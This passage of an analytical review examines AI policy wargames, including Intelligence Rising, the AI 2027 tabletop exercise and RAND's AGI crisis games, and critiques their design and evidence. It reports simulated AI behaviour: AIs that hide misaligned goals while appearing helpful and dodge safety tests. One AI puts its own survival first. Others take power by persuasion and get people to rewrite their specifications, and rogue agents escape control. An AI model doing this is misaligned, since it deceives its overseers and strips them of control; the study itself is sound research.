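The facilitator's rulings explain much of this result. When an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator typically required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. Chinese teams generally faced no such obstacle. This difference was an assumption built into the game, so the game can't confirm it, though it seems a reasonable reading of the two political systems.

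A merger could also turn two teams into one with a single set of moves, whereas a treaty left them separate. An optional rule let the facilitator ask each party to a treaty in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. In the few games with a treaty to slow or share AI development, usually at least one party cheated. Even if each of four parties had only a 20 per cent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat 59 per cent of the time. Asking also reminds players that they can cheat. In a fairer comparison, a team could cheat only if it thought of it unprompted and spent one of its two policy actions on it, and a nationalised company's managers could disobey.

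The most striking result is that no team about to deploy radically transformative AI ever chose to wait because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game. In some games, players had paused AI development earlier, which frequently led to better endings.

This pattern deserves more weight than the others because the players' own opinions should have pushed them towards waiting. Many of them worried about AI risk in real life, and in almost every game at least one team championed safety. The rules allowed waiting, and the facilitator pointed out the option. There are two main explanations left. Either waiting looked useless because a rival was often about to deploy too, or the players wanted to see how the story ended after four hours of play. Facilitators could tell these apart by offering the same choice to a team whose rivals are years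 behind, since competition wouldn't explain that team's refusal to wait.

### The facilitator's part in the result

In a game with free-form actions, the facilitator can influence the result without meaning to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that they pushed the story in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". They designed the game, ran it, and drew on their memories of it to write the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks.

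The influence on players begins before the first move, when they learn from the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, that they will face dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development". A player who believes this may race because the game is supposed to be about a race. During play, the facilitator decides how policy actions turn out and tells everyone what has happened in the world, which affects what they worry about next. A facilitator who describes a stolen model in detail and a safety conference in half a sentence suggests to players that the theft matters more.

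A facilitator's slight bias adds up over a game, even if no single ruling looks unfair. Suppose a war breaks out only if four rulings in a row go against peace. If each ruling has an even chance of going against peace, war breaks out in 6 per cent of games. If a slightly pessimistic facilitator raises that chance to 60 per cent, war breaks out in 13 per cent of games, about twice as often.

The facilitators report that running Intelligence Rising made them considerably more worried about a military conflict over AI. It also made them more willing to accept China winning an AI race, provided that an agreement protects the independence of Western states. These views may be sensible, but a facilitator who now expects war can let that expectation influence rulings in the next game, and a war in that game will then seem to confirm it. Sharing lessons from the games makes the three facilitators'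 rulings more consistent, but it also spreads any mistake to all of them.

Comparing Avin's games with Fox's would be an easy way to check whether the facilitator influenced the results. The facilitators handled some questions differently, such as whether a company can be nationalised and how safe an advanced system is. Avin and Fox each ran about 20 games, enough for a rough comparison of how such questions turned out. A large difference would suggest that the facilitator mattered, although their groups of players also differed. Similar results would be less informative, because Avin and Fox might share the same bias. Testing for a shared bias would require someone with quite different views on AI to run the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build and run their own games.

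The designers also chose which actors the facilitator has to think about. In the free-form games, they had tried many more roles and found that actors who could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it hardly affected the outcome. But those games had no rules, so the facilitator decided what such actors could achieve. The structured game focused on governments and very large companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small start-ups turned out to produce the most innovative AI. They had included Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI, and had not foreseen how important OpenAI would become.

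The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that players would take rapid change seriously and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. By 2024, they thought this pace had been surprisingly accurate.

### Effects on players, and later versions

The facilitators' impression is that players come to see radical change from AI as possible, become humbler about their own plans, and take cyber security and computer chips more seriously. The last change is unsurprising, since the game makes security and chips important.

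These impressions come from talking to players during and just after the game, when people tend to be enthusiastic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that separate research, based on surveys and interviews, was under way to assess the game's influence on players more rigorously. To show that the game changes minds, an evaluation would need to question players before the game and some months later, and compare them with a similar group who spent the afternoon at a lecture on the same subject.

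CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions of the game, including a board game for education and a free-form role-play for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity set up in 2022, now manages them. Together with Google DeepMind and a British government research agency, the charity also presented Science 2030, a game about the next five years of AI in science, at a June 2026 festival session described in SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

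Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded every game that used the policy tree, because it changed the rules so much, but those games may be the most useful evidence for judging the 43 they included. In the 43 games, government players struggled to invent effective policies, and the facilitators took this as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. The policy tree brings some of that expertise into the game. If governments with the tree still fall behind, a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem, and the limit of two actions per turn would be the next rule to change.

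## The AI 2027 tabletop exercise

In the tabletop exercise that accompanies *AI 2027* (2025), a player controls the AI, and the others have to guess that player's goals. Intelligence Rising instead uses dice to decide whether an advanced AI system is safe. *AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on AI governance at OpenAI. The scenario follows AI from the unreliable assistants of 2025 to systems that surpass people at every task by the end of 2027.

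The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Players take the roles of the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of the leading AI company and others with influence over AI. Some roles represent whole groups. Adler (2025), in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, recalls that one man played the entire AI safety community.

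Each round lasts half an hour and represents a few months. The players decide what their characters do, and a facilitator from the project guides the story. AI improves at the pace of the scenario unless somebody slows it down.

### Why play starts in April 2027

When the game opens, an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers. China is close behind and has stolen the model's weights, so it can run its own copy. Both sides are using their AI to speed up AI research.

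The organisers chose April 2027 because it is the last point in their scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments are unlikely to intervene significantly before an AI can do a research engineer's job, and that no AI company will have good enough security to keep China out. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, which nobody can extrapolate from a trend. So they forecast events up to April 2027 and have people play out what follows. This approach is sensible if the forecast is good.

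Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It calls what follows much less predictable, because AI starts to accelerate its own development. It also says that the progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The game's opening position therefore already depends on the less predictable part of the forecast.

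The exercise also takes a decision away from the players, because it starts after China has stolen a model. In the scenario, China's leaders wonder in mid-2026 whether to steal the existing model or wait for a better one, since they may get only one chance. That would be a good choice to put to someone playing China.

### Playing the AI

The person who plays the AI begins by rolling dice for its values, which can include aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Adler rolled an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. The dice reflect a view, shared by Adler and the organisers, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, and that a company training one is therefore relying partly on luck.

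A player whose AI has misaligned goals can be helpful for several rounds and wait, while the other players try to infer those goals from the AI's actions. In a game that Thomas Kwa played, the AI sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies' tests missed the problem because they mainly looked for outrageous acts, which this AI wouldn't have committed. Kwa suspects that real companies also lack good tests for power-seeking or persuasion. A single die roll for safety could not have produced this failure, because it depended on the AI being only moderately misaligned while the tests were designed to catch a much worse one.

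One of that AI's goals was to follow its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its model should behave. The players used OpenAI's actual specification as a reference. The AI gave first priority to principles such as human rights and second priority to the system prompt, which contains its operator's standing instructions. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who was physically at the computers and could write those instructions.

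The obvious weakness is that a human can't play a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Adler says his plans were probably all worse than what a real one could think of. This would make the AI in the game too weak, although the game could also overstate its powers of persuasion. Kwa came away thinking that an AI could effectively take over the world by persuasion well before it was superhuman at it. By then, everyone in a position of power needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited every conflict between the humans. They could even get people to rewrite the specification to suit the AI's values. Kwa isn't sure that real systems will be as persuasive as the ones in these games. Nobody at the table can produce superhuman rhetoric, so somebody has to decide whether it persuades the president, and a decision that favors the AI can determine the outcome of the game.

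One person also has to represent a very large number of AIs. A reader of Kwa's account objected that copies of one model with different instructions will have different goals, so the real world would contain thousands or millions of separate AIs where the game had a handful. The game partly reflected this, since AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. But the copies in OpenAI's data centres, which had almost the same instructions, made up 20 per cent of all AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five biggest factions controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. Using a few factions is a fair simplification if computing power is that concentrated in reality, but otherwise the game makes a takeover look easier to coordinate than it would be.

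### What the organisers report

The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times and reports that most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments pay little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks always happen, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

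These are impressions, without published counts. "A few" out of 30 might mean three or six, and even an exact count would leave the underlying rate very uncertain. Three wars in 30 games would be compatible with a rate between about 2 and 27 per cent, even if the rules and the kind of players had never changed.

Several of the results also follow largely from the set-up. Kwa puts the start of his game about nine months before superintelligence, so if a round covers three months, superintelligence arrives after about three rounds unless somebody stops it. The organisers' summary doesn't describe the games that ended without superintelligence, which are the more interesting ones. Whether the AI is misaligned depends on the dice. If four of a die's six faces gave it misaligned goals, two thirds of games would start with a misaligned AI. The game also opens just after a cyberattack, so further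 cyberattacks are unsurprising.

The invasions of Taiwan and the wars are more informative because the starting position includes neither. Players chose them, or at least the steps that led to them. As in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator may have helped bring them about, and nobody outside the project can check how much.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

Kwa played two variants of the exercise, which together come close to an experiment. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent power, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The companies, the safety community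 and Europe behaved as the organisers expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each side could expect if the talks failed. The United States had more computing power, so without a deal it would probably win the race, with some risk that the AI took control. China would lose either way, so it was happy to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid of opposing the United States. In the second game, China was the one that wanted a pause, but it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about the risk.

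I find this explanation convincing as far as it goes, but it rests on one game of each kind.

The players made different choices, and the AI's goals came from a random draw. If half of all draws produced a dangerous AI, there would be a one-in-four chance of a harmless AI in the first game and a dangerous one in the second. A successful pause makes the draw matter less, but a fair comparison would still give the AI the same goals in both variants and play each variant several times.

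Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly by pushing for a deal early on, and he would like to see someone try again. China also had little time. If progress were five times slower, which *AI 2027* considers plausible, nine months would become almost four years, and China could build more chips, find allies or wait for an American election. The result may therefore apply only to a cautious China that reacts late. The designers could test this by changing only the pace.

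The first variant resembles a plan that the AI Futures Project later recommended in *AI 2040* (2026), in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that America is wise in this story "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test can't assume the political change on which the policy depends. He notes that the AI Futures Project itself gives the plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

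The objection holds for the likelihood of a pause, and it applies equally to Kwa's first game, which can't show that an American president would ever want one. But the game does test the next step, because whoever plays China can refuse. That test is useful because a plan that fails even with a wise American government is a bad plan.

Optimal China also produced a good example of emergent behaviour. Missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which immediately made Taiwan more important because it makes most of the advanced chips. If Taiwan's monthly output adds 3 per cent to the world's computing power, destroying four fifths of the existing stock raises that figure to 15 per cent. Bombing data centres therefore makes Taiwan more tempting to seize, without anyone having to write a rule to that effect. Kwa points out that the same could happen without missiles, if a much more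 efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip.

### The same game with farm animals

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the AI 2027 exercise about AGI and animal welfare. Sentient Futures, an organisation that works for the welfare of all sentient beings, had first run the original exercise once to learn the mechanics. It then wrote a new scenario, tried it at another event and revised it for Warsaw. The game had four rounds over three hours. Participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media.

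The exercise opened in January 2029, with J. D. Vance as American president and China exporting Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, to parts of Africa. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Advocates ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa but hardly affected consumers, because the chicken was cheap and available. Vegan employees of a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until after the second round, when it was announced that American companies had developed AGI. The strikers were now replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

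The strike shows that new actors can raise questions nobody in the original exercise has a reason to ask, such as whether AI companies' own staff could force a change of policy and how long they would have that power. The players discovered that staff would have to act before AGI could replace them, a deadline that applies to many other causes. This depends on the assumption that AGI can replace a company's staff almost at once, but an advocate planning such a strike would do well to consider it.

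The ending was much less original. A short pause agreement on AI collapsed, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China stockpiled food, and by the last round a world war seemed close. The earlier game with the animal scenario had ended in the same escalation, which pushed animal welfare aside. The AI Futures Project reports a world war in only a few of its own games.

The adaptation kept the part of the exercise most likely to cause conflict between the two countries, two rival governments in a race for AGI, so the fact that conflict recurred with a different date, topic and players is not strong evidence that it is a robust result. Sentient Futures assigned roles according to what players already knew about, but it says that the game was only as good as their understanding of their characters. Next time, it would force more of the actions to concern animals instead of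 the AI race. That might well produce a more useful game for advocates, but it would not test the escalation, because a rule that keeps players away from the race also keeps them away from the war. A better test would be to leave the players free and start from a world in which several countries have equally good AI.

### Which came first

The games helped shape the scenario, which now sets their opening position and pace. *AI 2027* mentions about 25 games behind the scenario, while *About Us* mentions more than a dozen, with hundreds of people. Both can be true, but 25 fits "hundreds" better, because a dozen full games of 14 players would include only 168 people. If 25 is right, most of the 30-odd games in the organisers' summary took place before the scenario was finished and fed into it. Agreement between that summary and the scenario isn't independent support for the scenario.

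A mistake can easily survive this loop. Suppose the designers overestimate how quickly a thief can make use of stolen weights. In their games, China catches up at once, the Americans panic, and somebody attacks a data centre. The designers find this illuminating and write a scenario about stolen weights. New players read it, expect theft to be decisive, and panic as well. Running 50 such games would not improve anyone's estimate of how long it takes to put stolen weights to use.

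The method still has a fair amount in its favor. The games were only one of the scenario's sources, alongside extrapolated trends, separate forecasts and comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again, and they say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. The games also don't always follow the scenario, as Kwa's two show.

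The project makes the modest claim that the games have helped its own thinking and that of many participants. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. A game is a harsher version of that test, because the other players have their own goals and will look for flaws. A flaw that a player finds in a treaty is real wherever the scenario came from, but the loop undermines any claim about how likely an outcome is.

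The easiest fix would be to start some games from a different scenario. The project has offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and one of its early advisers, David Abecassis, wrote a different branch of *AI 2027*. Running the exercise from a slower scenario, written by someone who thinks the original is wrong, would show which results depend on starting in April 2027.

### The missing rulebook

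As of October 2026, the project doesn't appear to have published a full set of rules or a record of individual games. People who want to run the exercise can fill in a form. The figure of "over 30" games is probably out of date, because it comes from a page that still describes *AI 2027* as the project's first major release. Some of the secrecy is deliberate. Kwa played under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what happened but not who was there, so he didn't reveal even his own role. The rule probably helps participants such as congressional aides play freely, but it would still allow a log of moves and rulings without names.

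An online version would force the designers to write more down. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* is a call for a developer to build one that might eventually reach millions of people. Language models would play the other characters, so the game would not need a human facilitator. One interested developer asked where to find a description of the exercise and complained that the existing summary contained "precious little mechanical information". Sentient Futures has shared the materials and instructions for its animal-themed adaptation, so outsiders can repeat it more easily than the original.

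## RAND's AGI games for government officials

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises take two hours and usually put all the players on the same side. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. Nobody plays China or the AI. RAND runs the exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential and publishes reports on them, so outsiders can learn more about how they work than about how the AI 2027 exercise does.

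Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) base the series on the view, set out in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain, that the American government probably won't deal with most of them in advance. It is more likely to make policy in response to crises. Officials can still prepare for a crisis without knowing what form it will take, and the exercises are meant to show what they would need. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

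### Two hours and two turns

RAND researchers originally developed the Day After method for defence planning. The AGI version has 10 to 16 players, who do not prepare in advance. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss what the crisis means for the country, consider courses of action that their fictional staff have drawn up, and make a recommendation to the president.

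In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, usually bad. The players discuss the crisis again, and at the end the facilitator asks what they now think of their first recommendations. Some groups also consider what the government could have done before the crisis began.

The story takes place 12 to 18 months after the day of play, in a world that has otherwise hardly changed. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate its real head.

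A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND asks the same three questions about every run:

1. Which issues were the players trying to make sense of, and what information did they want?
2. Which capabilities did they wish they had?
3. Which playbooks, meaning response plans written in advance, did they need?

In Bartels's scheme, this is mainly system exploration, and nobody wins.

The short format makes the exercise easy to repeat with many kinds of people. When RAND published its first report in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players per run. RAND's programme page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now puts the total at "hundreds".

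### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in two months, starting in spring 2025. The committee meets after an enormous cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to decide how to respond, including whether to consider military action against suspected states and whether to shut down digital systems.

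A week later in the story, the committee learns that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, so their motives are unknown.

In the first turn, all four groups argued about who had done it, because the answer changed what they wanted to do, above all about China:

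| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly so that it can't spread | Essential partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to cooperate closely against a rogue AI.

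This makes it dangerous to act against the most likely suspect. Suppose a group thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China carried out the attack, a 30 per cent chance that a rogue AI did, and a 20 per cent chance that terrorists did. If the United States acts against China, there is an even chance that it has made an enemy of the country whose help it needs.

The scenario explains part of the result. The designers withheld the attacker's identity and made attribution (working out who was responsible) one of the decisions in the first turn, so any sensible group would have discussed it. They also wrote the courses of action that the fictional staff presented, and could have made them more opposed to one another than real options would be. The table still shows which mistake the players feared and what harm it would do, which is useful to anyone planning for such an attack.

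Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones.

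All four groups doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale. They wanted to know which machines were most dangerous and which parts of the infrastructure to unplug first. They had no list of these, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to identify individual facilities to disconnect, such as a particular pumping station.

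### Fighting an opponent nobody plays

Once the players knew about the agents, every group wanted to attack them, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The players also wanted to better understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it. All four groups considered international cooperation vital and wanted to set up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

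Two groups discussed the public's role. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous robots, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that people would smash machines the country needed to get out of the crisis. Neither group reached agreement, though both wanted the government to have a plan for what to tell people.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had spread in the scenario. If the designers had put the agents in just three data centres, the players might have been quite optimistic. Their pessimism is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to stop a real rogue AI.

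When participants in Robot Insurgency suggest isolating a data centre, the suggestion goes into the notes and nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere, might retaliate, or might do nothing because it had no goal that required the data centre. In the AI 2027 exercise, the person playing the AI would choose how it responds, and the choice might at least surprise the other players.

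### A wish list without prices

Players asked for capabilities including shutdown switches built into machines, quick analysis of unfamiliar AI models, secure communications, ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Some players thought analysing the models would need a partnership with AI companies, because those companies employ most of the experts. The playbooks cover diplomacy, targeted shutdowns, messages to the public, rules of engagement for an AI opponent, and ways to keep developing AI for cyber defence during an attack.

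Only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, although all four had recommended responses that relied on contacting companies and foreign governments. This is a good reason to repeat the exercise. If a quarter of all groups would notice such a problem, the chance that none notices it is 32 per cent with four groups and 6 per cent with ten. The number of groups that raise a point is also a poor measure of its importance, since compromised networks could have ruined the plans of the three groups that didn't mention them.

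Players in the RAND exercises could ask for capabilities such as backup food systems without paying for them, so the list shows what they wanted, but not what they would choose on a limited budget. The students in Lacey's game had a fixed budget, so it was informative that no team bought the aircraft carrier. RAND could give each group a budget after the second turn and have it buy capabilities at rough prices.

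The notes also contain some interpretation. Notetakers record both what players ask for and what the discussion implies they need, and analysts later turn these into findings. When a group asks whether another attack is coming, for example, the report infers a need for rapid analysis of cyberattacks. That is reasonable, but someone else might infer a need for better espionage.

Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again and giving players some of the capabilities that earlier groups wanted. Half the new groups might receive a reliable attribution of the attack within a day, while the other half played the original version. If the first half asked for fewer military measures against China, the capability would have changed their advice. The government might want to spend its money elsewhere if both halves recommended the same things. The four existing runs can't serve as that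 comparison, partly because the team made small changes to the scenario and courses of action as it went along.

### Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a crisis without an attack. American intelligence learns that China's Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

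The committee has to judge whether either claim is believable. Players often wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action and were ready to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the US lead over China in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players' estimates of how much time they had depended on how they defined "AGI".

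This result shows officials why advisers might disagree. That is more useful than a count of how many players favored each option, because in a group of 12, replacing a few players could change the recommendation from racing to negotiating. But the runs don't show who is right about the lasting advantage. Players arrived with their views on it, and two hours of discussion gave them no new evidence about AGI.

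In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can write and repair software. The United States has long had secret access to Chinese networks, but begins to lose it as LING MAO fixes the weaknesses that made it possible. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China, but LING MAO might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

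According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, players in the six sessions were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several took a "use it or lose it" view, even though they had little reliable information about what the system could do.

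The scenario creates this pressure because the access shrinks while the players talk. More importantly, the sessions had no Chinese team to respond to sabotage. If the SIGMA games on Vietnam had stopped after the American team's first orders, their reports might have recorded a striking willingness to bomb but not the quagmire that followed. Cyber Surprise therefore provides some evidence about what advisers might propose in the first hours of such a crisis, but not about whether they would still want it after China retaliated.

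### Viruses, propaganda and lost jobs

In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus created with AI and starts a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to get similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. Players disagreed over whether AI makes biological weapons somewhat easier to build or changes the threat altogether, and over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They also wondered how to protect the country without hindering science and business. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning.

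That choice has an advantage the players may not have intended. A system that detects an unusual virus early is useful however the virus originated, so its value doesn't depend on settling the argument about AI. But nobody played the outbreak forward with such a system in place, so it's unknown whether early warning would stop this particular virus.

RAND ran the Societal Warfare scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026 with former federal officials, academics, law students and its own researchers. In it, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking their jobs and their fears about its safety. Physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond. They also thought state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with the federal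 government.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* also says players found that propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. This may be true, but the games couldn't test it. The players acted as the president's advisers, nobody played the audience, and the designers decided that the campaign would work. At most, the players found this explanation plausible.

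RAND has also combined scenarios in a report that draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. It examines what preparations would help if social legitimacy, the economy and technical control all broke down. Two of its five scenarios were about energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and the others were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. An issue that recurs in all five is less likely to come from one scenario's details than one that recurs in four runs of Robot Insurgency. But the scenarios share designers, a format and the premise that AI has outpaced governance. If players in all five worry that governments are too slow, that premise may be the reason.

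RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society in the United States, Europe and Asia. In almost every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also noted that a government loses income tax when jobs disappear, just as more people need its help. Players saw a dilemma in competing with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, but the country could lose economic and political ground if it slowed down.

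The two sets of 26 games shouldn't be added to make 52, because the same run could count in both. Both sets include Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026, some of which may also appear elsewhere. Weighing the evidence requires a list of individual runs and the reports that use each one.

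For the economic games, an internal AI tool combined the notes, and people then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. This is a sensible way to handle many notes, but a summary of recurring themes can easily omit a remark made only once, such as the one about compromised telephone networks. RAND could check for such omissions by having someone who hasn't seen the summary read a few sets of notes and list the rare points it should include.

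### Why the second turn matters

The Day After exercises lack the feedback that Perla's definition of a war game requires, because the designers write both turns beforehand. In Robot Insurgency, for example, the agents have spread around the world a week later whether players recommend shutting down every robot in America or none.

The prepared second turn makes runs easier to compare because every group faces the same news, much as in the one-sided cyber game in Schneider and colleagues' experiment. It can also test a plan by removing something the plan relied on. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that did this in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for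 cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer, which gave ministers some leverage but also meant that acting against the company would involve admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. The leverage over FlowGPT's developer was now useless. The designers could thus show any group that had planned only to pressure one company that its plan was incomplete, without knowing the plan's details.

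A fixed second turn works badly when the crisis depends on how others respond to the first. Suppose a group in Robot Insurgency blames China and recommends sending ships towards Taiwan. A week later it learns that China was innocent and asks Beijing for help. In reality, China would have spent that week watching an American fleet approach, and might refuse or ask for the ships to leave first. The exercise moves straight from the accusation to the request for cooperation, so the players never deal with the damage from their mistake. This gap is serious because the danger of blaming the wrong country is the best-supported finding of the four runs.

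The scenario could easily include a Chinese team, because the attacks happen worldwide and Chinese leaders would be asking the same questions as the Americans. If each side moved forces as a precaution, each would see the other's movements as a sign of guilt, and the two governments could end up close to war over an attack neither had made. This escalation would arise from the two teams' decisions without being scripted, so it can't occur in a game with only an American team.

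### Tsunami and Breakwater

RAND also has separate games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which national leaders develop AGI and bring it into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. The Day After exercises focus on how a government would handle a sudden shock, while Tsunami covers how AGI would affect relations between states throughout its development and deployment. The paper draws lessons about how nations might behave and how to design games on such subjects.

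An invented example shows what a game between nations can add. Four countries have AGI and must decide whether to put it in charge of their armed forces. Country A will do so regardless of the others. B will do so if at least one other country has, C if at least two have, and D if all three others have. A goes first, which leads B, then C, then D to follow. AI now controls all four countries' armed forces, although three of the governments would rather have waited.

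Suppose RAND tested each country in a separate exercise and told it that no other country had acted. Only A would hand over its forces. RAND would correctly report that most governments are cautious, but a forecast based on that finding would be completely wrong. The result is also fragile, because if A too preferred to wait until one other country had acted, no country would hand over its forces.

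One-team exercises could reveal this pattern if the designers ran them for each country with zero, one, two and three rivals having already acted. That would take at least 16 runs, and the designers would have to know in advance that the number of rivals that had acted mattered. With four teams in one game, the players can find other options. D might offer B a security guarantee in return for waiting, or C might secretly put its forces under AI control so that nobody follows its example. The referee would then have to decide whether the guarantee was believable or whether the secret got out, which brings back the adjudication problems in Intelligence Rising.

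Any result from Tsunami should therefore be tested by changing one rule and playing again. If teams rush to deploy AGI, the first rules to check are the reward for deploying early and how much each team can see of the others' progress. It would be much more interesting if teams still rushed after the reward shrank than if they stopped.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces a newer game, Breakwater, and gives initial observations from its first plays. RAND uses the game to study when one country might use cyberattacks or military force to slow down the other's AI industry, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the willingness to take risks, and what keeps the rivalry stable. RAND has also studied the rivalry with a mathematical model, but a model can't show what ways out of it players would invent.

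RAND could use Breakwater to check the results of Cyber Surprise, in which many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system. Teams on both sides could start from the situation in which those players recommended sabotage, to test whether American players still choose it when they expect a live opponent to respond. If they do, the one-sided format doesn't fully explain their willingness to escalate.

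### What more players can and can't show

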